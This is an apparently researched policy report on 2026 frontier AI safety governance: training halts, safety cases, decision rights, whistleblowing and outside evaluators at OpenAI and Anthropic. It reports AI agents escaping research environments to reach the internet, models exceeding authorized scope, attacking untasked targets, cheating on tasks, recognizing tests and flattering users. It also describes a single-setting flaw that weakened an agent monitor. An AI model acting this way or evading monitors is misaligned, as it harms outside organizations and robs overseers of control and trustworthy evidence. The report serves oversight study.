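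The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their environments and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy route that also hid the agents' activity from its monitors.

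A second incident and a deliberate search revealed several openings that the August repairs had left. This supports OpenAI's decision to halt for longer than fixing one configuration mistake would have taken. It also suggests that the company had restarted its largest run too early, although outsiders cannot tell whether that run was the one involved on 20 September.

OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before resuming training. METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In its lawsuit, California counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety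 agreement with four firms*.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while its training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed a broader rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging in AI models, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

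The proposal moves the decision earlier. Most safety frameworks require a company to justify itself before it releases a model, but the July attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The Indian Express describes what such a case would cover:

- **Behaviour.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, check their training data, and track how often the model recognizes that it is in a test. They should set limits on that recognition beyond which work stops.
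- **Containment.** They should have their own advanced models attack the training environment and every service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring.** They should watch the model live, page someone when it misbehaves and pause the run automatically. They should also store records in a form that neither models nor staff can alter.

OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that reward it. If the graders punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitors would lose their best evidence. The decline in Astra's monitorability makes this a practical concern.

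The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. OpenAI was still working on a formal framework when it published them, but six weeks later it had already made part of the idea compulsory for itself. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room and now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It is unclear who approves these cases or how thorough they are.

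### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed on 18 November that the company had held the model back.

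This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of an evaluation stopping a planned release. Unusually, the result concerned the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. OpenAI had no published rule requiring it to withhold a model for this reason, so the decision was discretionary, and it is unclear what result would have been good enough for release.

The decision is also a reason to take less reassurance from the September tests. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it respected restrictions and kept to its authorized scope. Within weeks, the next version did worse in this respect. A good result for one model evidently does not carry over to its successor, even when the same company trains both with the same aims.

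Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have, because it could keep selling the earlier model. It also introduced other 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. On 5 November it released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. So in practice, a Critical rating now determines who can use a model and under what safeguards, more than whether OpenAI releases it.

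### New practice under an old framework

In its November account, OpenAI described three stages for a model: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

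The account makes it possible to compare OpenAI's rules at three points in 2026.

| | Before the July attack | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Focused on internal use and the most advanced training runs | All training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | All output of frontier models in research and internal use |
| Internet access in training | Isolation that a model could get past | Several barriers, strictest for Astra and hacking work | No connection to the live internet |
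| Stopping a model | No comparable company-wide time limit announced | Staff pause a job if they cannot dismiss a serious alert in 30 minutes | Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet; output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction |

The change in the last row improves how jobs are stopped as well as how quickly. Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model itself, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. Research jobs also lose access if Control Room fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which accounted for nearly all of the delay in September.

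These are the strictest rules in OpenAI's history on how it develops models, but they are not in the Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework and promised to involve outside organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. As of late November, it does not appear to have published a new version. None of the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November contains one, and the April 2025 version seems to remain in force. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October, but that document describes how models should behave, not when the company must stop. The Next Web reported that in July OpenAI broke up the team responsible for the framework, which may have slowed the rewrite.

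Three months is not a long delay for a serious rewrite, especially when the rules were still changing in response to new failures. A text finalized in August would have included barriers that failed in September. But for now the new requirements exist mainly in blog posts, and a company can drop a practice described in a post without publishing anything. Changes to a framework are easier to spot because readers can compare two versions line by line. If OpenAI doubled the 30-minute limit or monitored fewer jobs to save computing power, outsiders might not find out.

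OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed a different kind of threshold, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of general ability. OpenAI would measure that level partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

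Such a threshold would apply even to dangers nobody had thought to list. But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without passing the next level.

### Anthropic's suspensions

Anthropic had a similar problem. In late July it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during evaluations it had misconfigured. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

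Both companies' safety frameworks were built around what a model can do, and they gave little guidance once a model had done something harmful. Neither company's response to its incidents followed from a capability threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covered cyberattacks, so the company stopped work at its own discretion. OpenAI's framework did cover them and governed what happened to Astra, but no model's rating triggered the halt in September.

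The pauses also involved different trade-offs. OpenAI continued some evaluations of Astra under stricter controls and used the results to raise the rating to Critical. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, which removed an immediate danger but also a source of evidence about how capable its models were becoming. That was sensible for a few weeks while it repaired the tests, but it would not be if training continued for long without them.

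InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI cited its own halt as an example of a safety decision that hurt it competitively and that it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

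## Inside the companies: who proposes, approves and resists a revision

The OpenAI executives who halted training in September 2026 and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra also make the final decision on changes to the company's thresholds. At Anthropic, the board makes that decision. Both companies explain in some detail who makes these decisions, while Google DeepMind explains very little.

### Who has the right to decide

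| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the risk report |
| Decides on development and release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Proposes changes to the rules | Not specified; the advisory group reviews proposals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
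| Approves changes to the rules | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff from across the company. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. The group influences the evidence because it approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and can ask for deeper tests.

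However, OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster" and that leadership may decide without it. If the group wants another month of testing, the chief executive or a delegate must agree to delay the release.

OpenAI uses the same process to change the framework. The group recommends a change and leadership decides, so an executive can rewrite a threshold that limits his own decisions, on the advice of people he appointed. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but OpenAI does not promise that the committee will see a decision before it takes effect.

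This arrangement does little to force a revision. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The rewrite was under way in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it in September, apparently still under the old text. Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, it broke no rule, and nobody in the company had a duty to hold the release until the new rules were ready.

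The advisory group's role is even less firmly defined in OpenAI's newer procedures. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every release within the framework's scope, but in its November account of the safety reviews between research, internal use and release, OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review the company's determinations.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, covers the company's legal duties and has a separate list of who can propose changes. The advisory group, executive leadership and five officeholders can do so, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel (OpenAI, 2026).

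Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy and rules on what its wording means. These rulings can matter as much as formal revisions. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its autonomy test by choosing one reading of an unclear passage, without amending the policy.

Anthropic's board has to approve every revision, which is a stronger check than OpenAI's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust only has to be consulted. Since version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The trust can therefore get a second opinion that management did not ask for, but it can't use that opinion to block a release. Anthropic can also keep a review private if the trust's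 request is the only reason it was required. Outside the policy, the trust has the stronger power to appoint members of the board.

Anthropic has also dropped the trust's right to advance notice of some releases. Under the earlier policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the trust received each decision to release a model that needed stronger safeguards, along with the supporting reports, before the company went ahead. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to share its decisions "promptly" after approving a risk report, and those reports come out every three to six months, not with each model. The trust may still learn of releases in advance through the briefings, but Anthropic does not tie them to release dates.

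Google DeepMind says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to its framework. Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of which bodies these are or whether they can refuse a change. An outsider can't tell from this who would have to approve raising one of the company's thresholds.

### Reporting a broken rule

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These other routes matter because the officer interprets the policy and approves decisions under it, so many complaints would concern the officer's own judgement.

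Anthropic promises to investigate every report and to protect the person who made it. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

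The company revised this procedure internally in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. The new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally is useful when the text is unclear, as with a disputed footnote, because an employee may not want to accuse a colleague.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, examined the procedure and found that it covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time. The channel seems to be open to some outsiders, such as research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

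OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, though access to highly sensitive material is limited. That right is valuable because employees can hardly challenge a decision without knowing what the testers found.

These channels are mainly for reporting departures from the rules, and they help much less when the company changes the rules. If an employee thinks a new threshold is too high, but the board or the chief executive has approved it, there is no breach to report as long as the company follows it. The employee can argue with colleagues, speak publicly or leave, but has no formal way to make anyone reconsider the change.

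### What other developers lack

Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed describe even fewer internal checks. Eight scored 0% for having a dedicated risk executive, three scored 25%, and Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven, including OpenAI, scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are strong in almost opposite places.

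| Feature scored | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Committee that advises management on risk | 90% | 10% |
| Ability to challenge management | 50% | 25% |
| Board committee for risk | 90% | 25% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 25% | 90% |

Anthropic scored 49% on risk governance overall, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the industry's best existing practice on every point would have scored 75%.

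These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may have better controls than it describes. Google, for example, may well have internal auditors who review its AI work. The scores also don't show whether a committee with a good written mandate ever stops anything. OpenAI got 90% for its advisory group even though leadership can ignore it. Decisions made under pressure help show how much such rights matter in practice.

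### How long the testers get

The first well-known dispute concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

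The launch date and the release are documented, but the complaints about the process rest largely on anonymous accounts. In those accounts, the testers knew how thorough their work had been, but executives controlled the date. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the testers could report doubts, but only leadership or the board could refuse the release. OpenAI later published scores for GPT-4o that its rules allowed, so a rushed test did not necessarily produce a wrong result, though it left less time to check.

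In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. People familiar with the process said staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, down from months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covered the dispute alongside the new Preparedness Framework. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the balance between speed and thoroughness.

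OpenAI's argument was reasonable, because software can run and score a large set of tests much faster than it could in 2023, so fewer days need not mean less testing. But automation doesn't shorten every test. A laboratory trial with novices still takes weeks or months, and an expert who notices something odd needs time to investigate it.

The new framework, published the same month, fitted the shorter timetable. OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases required evaluations that could keep up. Every covered model would go through automated tests, and the advisory group could ask for "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI set no minimum testing period. If automated test results stayed below the warning levels, the group could recommend that no further action be taken, and the slower deep dives would not be done.

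The pressure on testing time may have shaped this rule, or faster development may have led to both. In either case, the framework gave testers no new way to resist a release date. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, with their four biological evaluations, the day after publishing the framework.

### When testers said a model felt wrong

About a week later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged impulsive behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The episode is unusually useful because the main evidence is OpenAI's own published explanation, not accounts from anonymous staff.

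Before the release, results looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial of the new version with a small number of users. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement that could have supported or refuted their impression. It weighed their imprecise warning against the favourable results, released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

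The testers' concern reached the people who made the decision, but the testers had no result in a form that could carry as much weight as the user metrics. Those metrics were also flawed, because people may well prefer a model that flatters them, at least for the first few days.

The Preparedness Framework gave nobody a reason to step in, because it applies to an update only if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and it has no threshold for being too agreeable. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion ten days earlier, though it isn't clear that the old category would have caught this problem either.

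Afterwards, OpenAI changed its launch criteria. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking its release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and more hands-on checks before launch.

OpenAI's response is fairly convincing evidence that it learned from the failure. The new rule addressed what had actually gone wrong and made future releases harder, and the company admitted that it had overruled a correct warning. But it did not give testers a vote, so their doubts can now block a launch only if the people in charge of the launch agree.

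### OpenAI reorganizes its safety staff in 2026

OpenAI's safety leadership changed shortly after the company released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, describes an internal note announcing that Heidecke was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, and the safety department moved under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. It is unclear whether Heidecke had objected to any particular decision.

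Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in the design of models and products. That could help a great deal, because engineers who join a project in its last week can object to the result but can no longer change how the company trains the model.

At OpenAI, the same executive now oversees research and safety, which makes safety checks less independent. Companies in other high-risk industries often separate the people who take a risk from those who check it, so that the checkers do not answer to someone responsible for delivering the product.

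The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

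Both accounts describe senior staff who each take responsibility for one subject, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now saw the whole picture, although according to OpenAI, Jain should.

The three leaders' subjects match the framework's three tracked categories, but it is unclear who handles dangers that fall between them. OpenAI's statement does not mention anyone for its research categories, which include long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. Both were central to the Hugging Face attack, which happened weeks before the reported change.

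OpenAI could reorganize its preparedness team without revising its framework because the 2025 version doesn't mention the team. The 2023 version had set up both a dedicated preparedness team and the advisory group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The 2025 version still assigns duties to the advisory group. Yeniçağ reports that OpenAI kept the post of head of preparedness, so at least the person in that post can still propose changes to the framework.

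In August, OpenAI stopped many research jobs until they met new security requirements, which does not suggest that safety staff had become powerless. Glaese told reporters that researchers would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive in charge of both research and safety could impose that delay without winning an argument between two departments. But the halt followed a public disaster, so it is little guide to what she or anyone else would do when the only evidence is a tester's unease.

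Staff can also press a company from outside its formal process. A staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such letters any role in its procedure for revising thresholds, and it is unclear whether this one altered a threshold or a release. Resigning is a greater sacrifice and can have more influence, but people who resign lose their part in future decisions and their access to the test results.

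### Discretion or a veto

The first argument for leaving the final decision to executives is speed. After the July attack, OpenAI had to stop risky jobs before it understood what had gone wrong. A committee that needed agreement or a full report might have taken days. OpenAI's framework lets the advisory group handle urgent reports quickly, but someone still has to act in the meantime.

Executives also have to weigh conflicting evidence, as Anthropic did with the biological tests of Claude Opus 4. If every specialist could block a release over the worst result in their own field, a company might never release anything. Having one person make the decision also makes it clear whom to blame, whereas members of a committee can each assume that someone else checked the difficult part.

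Those who favour an internal veto point out that executives also bear the commercial cost of waiting. Executives have to think about investors, customers and rivals, and they see the cost of a delay at once, while the harm from a release may never come. The people who had doubts about the GPT-4o update were right, but they didn't have the authority to stop it.

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which 5 are dangerous. Its reviewers object to 4 of the dangerous ones and to 10 of the 95 safe ones. Only 4 of their 14 objections (29%) are correct, so an executive will come to think that the reviewers worry too much.

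Suppose that reviewers with a veto stop 4 dangerous releases and needlessly delay 10 safe ones. If an executive instead overrules half of their objections without being able to tell which are sound, then on average 2 more dangerous models are released and 5 safe ones avoid a delay. The veto is better if a dangerous release does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless delay (5 ÷ 2). That is almost certainly true for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it may not be for one with an irritating personality. An executive who is good at recognizing sound objections would do better than the veto, but the company would need a record of past objections to know whether it had such an executive.

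Reviewers with a veto would also feel pressure to reach convenient findings. Karnofsky, who spent a year pressing Anthropic to rewrite its policy, had felt the same pressure. If leadership appointed the reviewers for a year at a time, as it does with OpenAI's advisory group, it could replace those who used the veto.

A more modest right would let reviewers send a disputed decision to the board before the company acts on it. Only decisions to go ahead would have to wait, so the chief executive could still stop dangerous work immediately. Anthropic already does something similar for risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors.

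The value of a board's approval depends on the questions the board asks. Anthropic's rules required its board to approve the new weapons threshold of May 2026, two weeks before the company released Mythos 5. Anthropic has not said whether the directors knew how the model compared with the old wording when they voted.

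## Outside testers: from invited tests to embedded evaluators

When a company's directors vote on a new threshold, most of what they know about the test results comes from the company's own staff. Outside testers can give directors and the public a second account. But nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission, so testers have to negotiate what they see, how long they have, who pays and what they may publish, and each of these terms limits what they can conclude.

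### What a tester has to negotiate

Developers keep training a model until shortly before its release, so results from an early version may not hold for the final one. OpenAI wrote in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. METR (2026) could test the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual protections. When a model refuses a task, a tester who has only the protected version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or is declining to use it.

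Most outside testers send a model tasks over the internet, which tells them about the model but little about the company's systems around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that a METR employee found in March 2026, after three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely to monitor that agent. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester could have questioned the same model for months without finding it. But METR had examined only part of the system, so it could not vouch for the rest.

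Time limits have a similar effect. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. At five seconds each, one person would need about 1,670 hours just to read the messages. The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They also could not query the model involved to test their explanations of what it had done.

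A tester paid by a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A tester with its own funding is freer. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But independent funding does not give a tester access to an unreleased model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for a test or merely agrees to one.

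Publication terms vary, even for the same tester. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says those companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. The report states whether any redaction was important to its conclusions.

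The terms were worse for a trial at OpenAI in July and August 2026, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Unlike readers of the *Frontier Risk Report*, readers of the summary can't tell whether something important is missing.

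### Who can walk away

If negotiations fail, a developer can release its model with one fewer outside test or invite a tester who asks for less, but the tester has no other way to get the model. The frameworks do little to change this. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promises to use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's to do so "when available and feasible". OpenAI has since weakened its written promise of access, and Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations for several weeks in the summer of 2026, though it had a safety reason.

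Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. A company with such a clause could wait for the results and withdraw if it disliked them.

A developer can benefit from this without threatening anyone. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Testers with less money or a weaker reputation probably feel the same pressure more strongly.

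A developer that drops a respected critic looks as if it has something to hide, which gives it some reason not to do so. Anthropic kept working with METR after a harsh review in May 2026 and gave it deeper access in October. So criticism does not automatically end an arrangement, but a tester can't know in advance how much a developer will tolerate.

### What OpenAI did with 22 recommendations

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is one of the few cases where outsiders can check what a developer did with advice. Before releasing the model with open weights in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring it up to the High level. The company trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do well at biology or hacking. METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method.

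OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned better elicitation or further tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI within 14 business days (METR, 2025). An earlier version of the guidelines had included safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI reported in the model card that it had received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data about faulty laboratory procedures, built a new test that could not have leaked into the training data, and separated refusals from genuine failures. The better training data could have pushed the model over the High threshold, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of it, so the decision did not change.

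OpenAI explained why it had refused three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted every evaluation to use the best of several attempts. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little from rerunning the others.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find errors in laboratory procedures, because it reflected real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
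- They asked how much an open model could add by answering where closed models refuse. OpenAI thought that the comparison would show little, since its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in tasks.

It published no reasons for the other eight refusals, although it gave METR reasons for the METR recommendations it had turned down.

OpenAI may have had a reason to keep ProtocolQA besides filling a gap. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines in three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI required a model to beat the experts in all four before rating it High, ProtocolQA was keeping o3 below that threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the rule, because OpenAI has not published its criteria. METR asked for them as one of its urgent recommendations. OpenAI first described a "holistic process", and when METR asked again,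 it replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

In its account, METR originally compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version on this point. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considered drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the removal and said that its conclusions had not changed. But outsiders would need to see how the draft and the final text differed to find out whether OpenAI's criteria had shifted.

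OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI's totals also leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations between them, six of them urgent, which is impossible, so the figures must have come from different ways of counting.

SecureBio's comparison of open models quickly went out of date. It found that a maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model available, though SecureBio had not retrained R1 in the same way. Two newer Chinese models then appeared, and OpenAI tested them itself and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. A new comparison was reasonable because the available models had changed, but it replaced an outside finding with the developer's own, more convenient one. This happened partly because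 the newer models had raised the baseline, the same effect that makes competitor clauses risky.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR review its reports on sabotage risk. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the company argued that this risk was very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The Anthropic team behind the report largely agreed with METR's review and with an internal one, but did not endorse every concern. It published the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus.

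Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its February 2026 Opus 4.6 report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's review of that version. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed that as well, published both reviews and explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. According to a machine-written summary on the website PulseAugur, two of METR's main concerns were that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessments and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

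METR also judged the redactions, which few outsiders can do. In its review of the March version, it considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material was important. This review is a good substitute for reading the full version if readers trust METR.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's first general risk report. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially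 before automating it fully.

Anthropic changed the report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached the same verdict. The report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had already released a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. In July, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research because it had found the old one hard to apply. METR's criticism may have contributed, but nobody has established that it did.

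These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote, and one publicly rejected the reasoning behind an important conclusion. There is no sign that any review delayed or reversed a release. Opus 4.6 was already on the market when METR's first review of its sabotage report appeared.

### The British tests of Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, but the results did not become public until 28 September. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and ran the model in a simulation. In some runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked. It did this considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models had ranked in the opposite order on OpenAI's honeypot test, which offered a different temptation.

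The public version had its classifiers on, so the institute's result doesn't show that customers were in danger. But for more than three weeks, anyone deciding whether to trust Astra had only the more favorable comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered and accepted the institute's results before the release or hadn't yet seen them.

Outside tests can also create risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Testers often need a model with weaker safeguards to measure what it can do, so they need containment at least as good as the developer's.

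### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer with almost as much access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei thought these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

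Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

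Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators published. That was more control than their executives had suggested. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, it would have less freedom than METR. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

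By mid-October Anthropic had given a six-person METR team employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, but he still preferred having them there.

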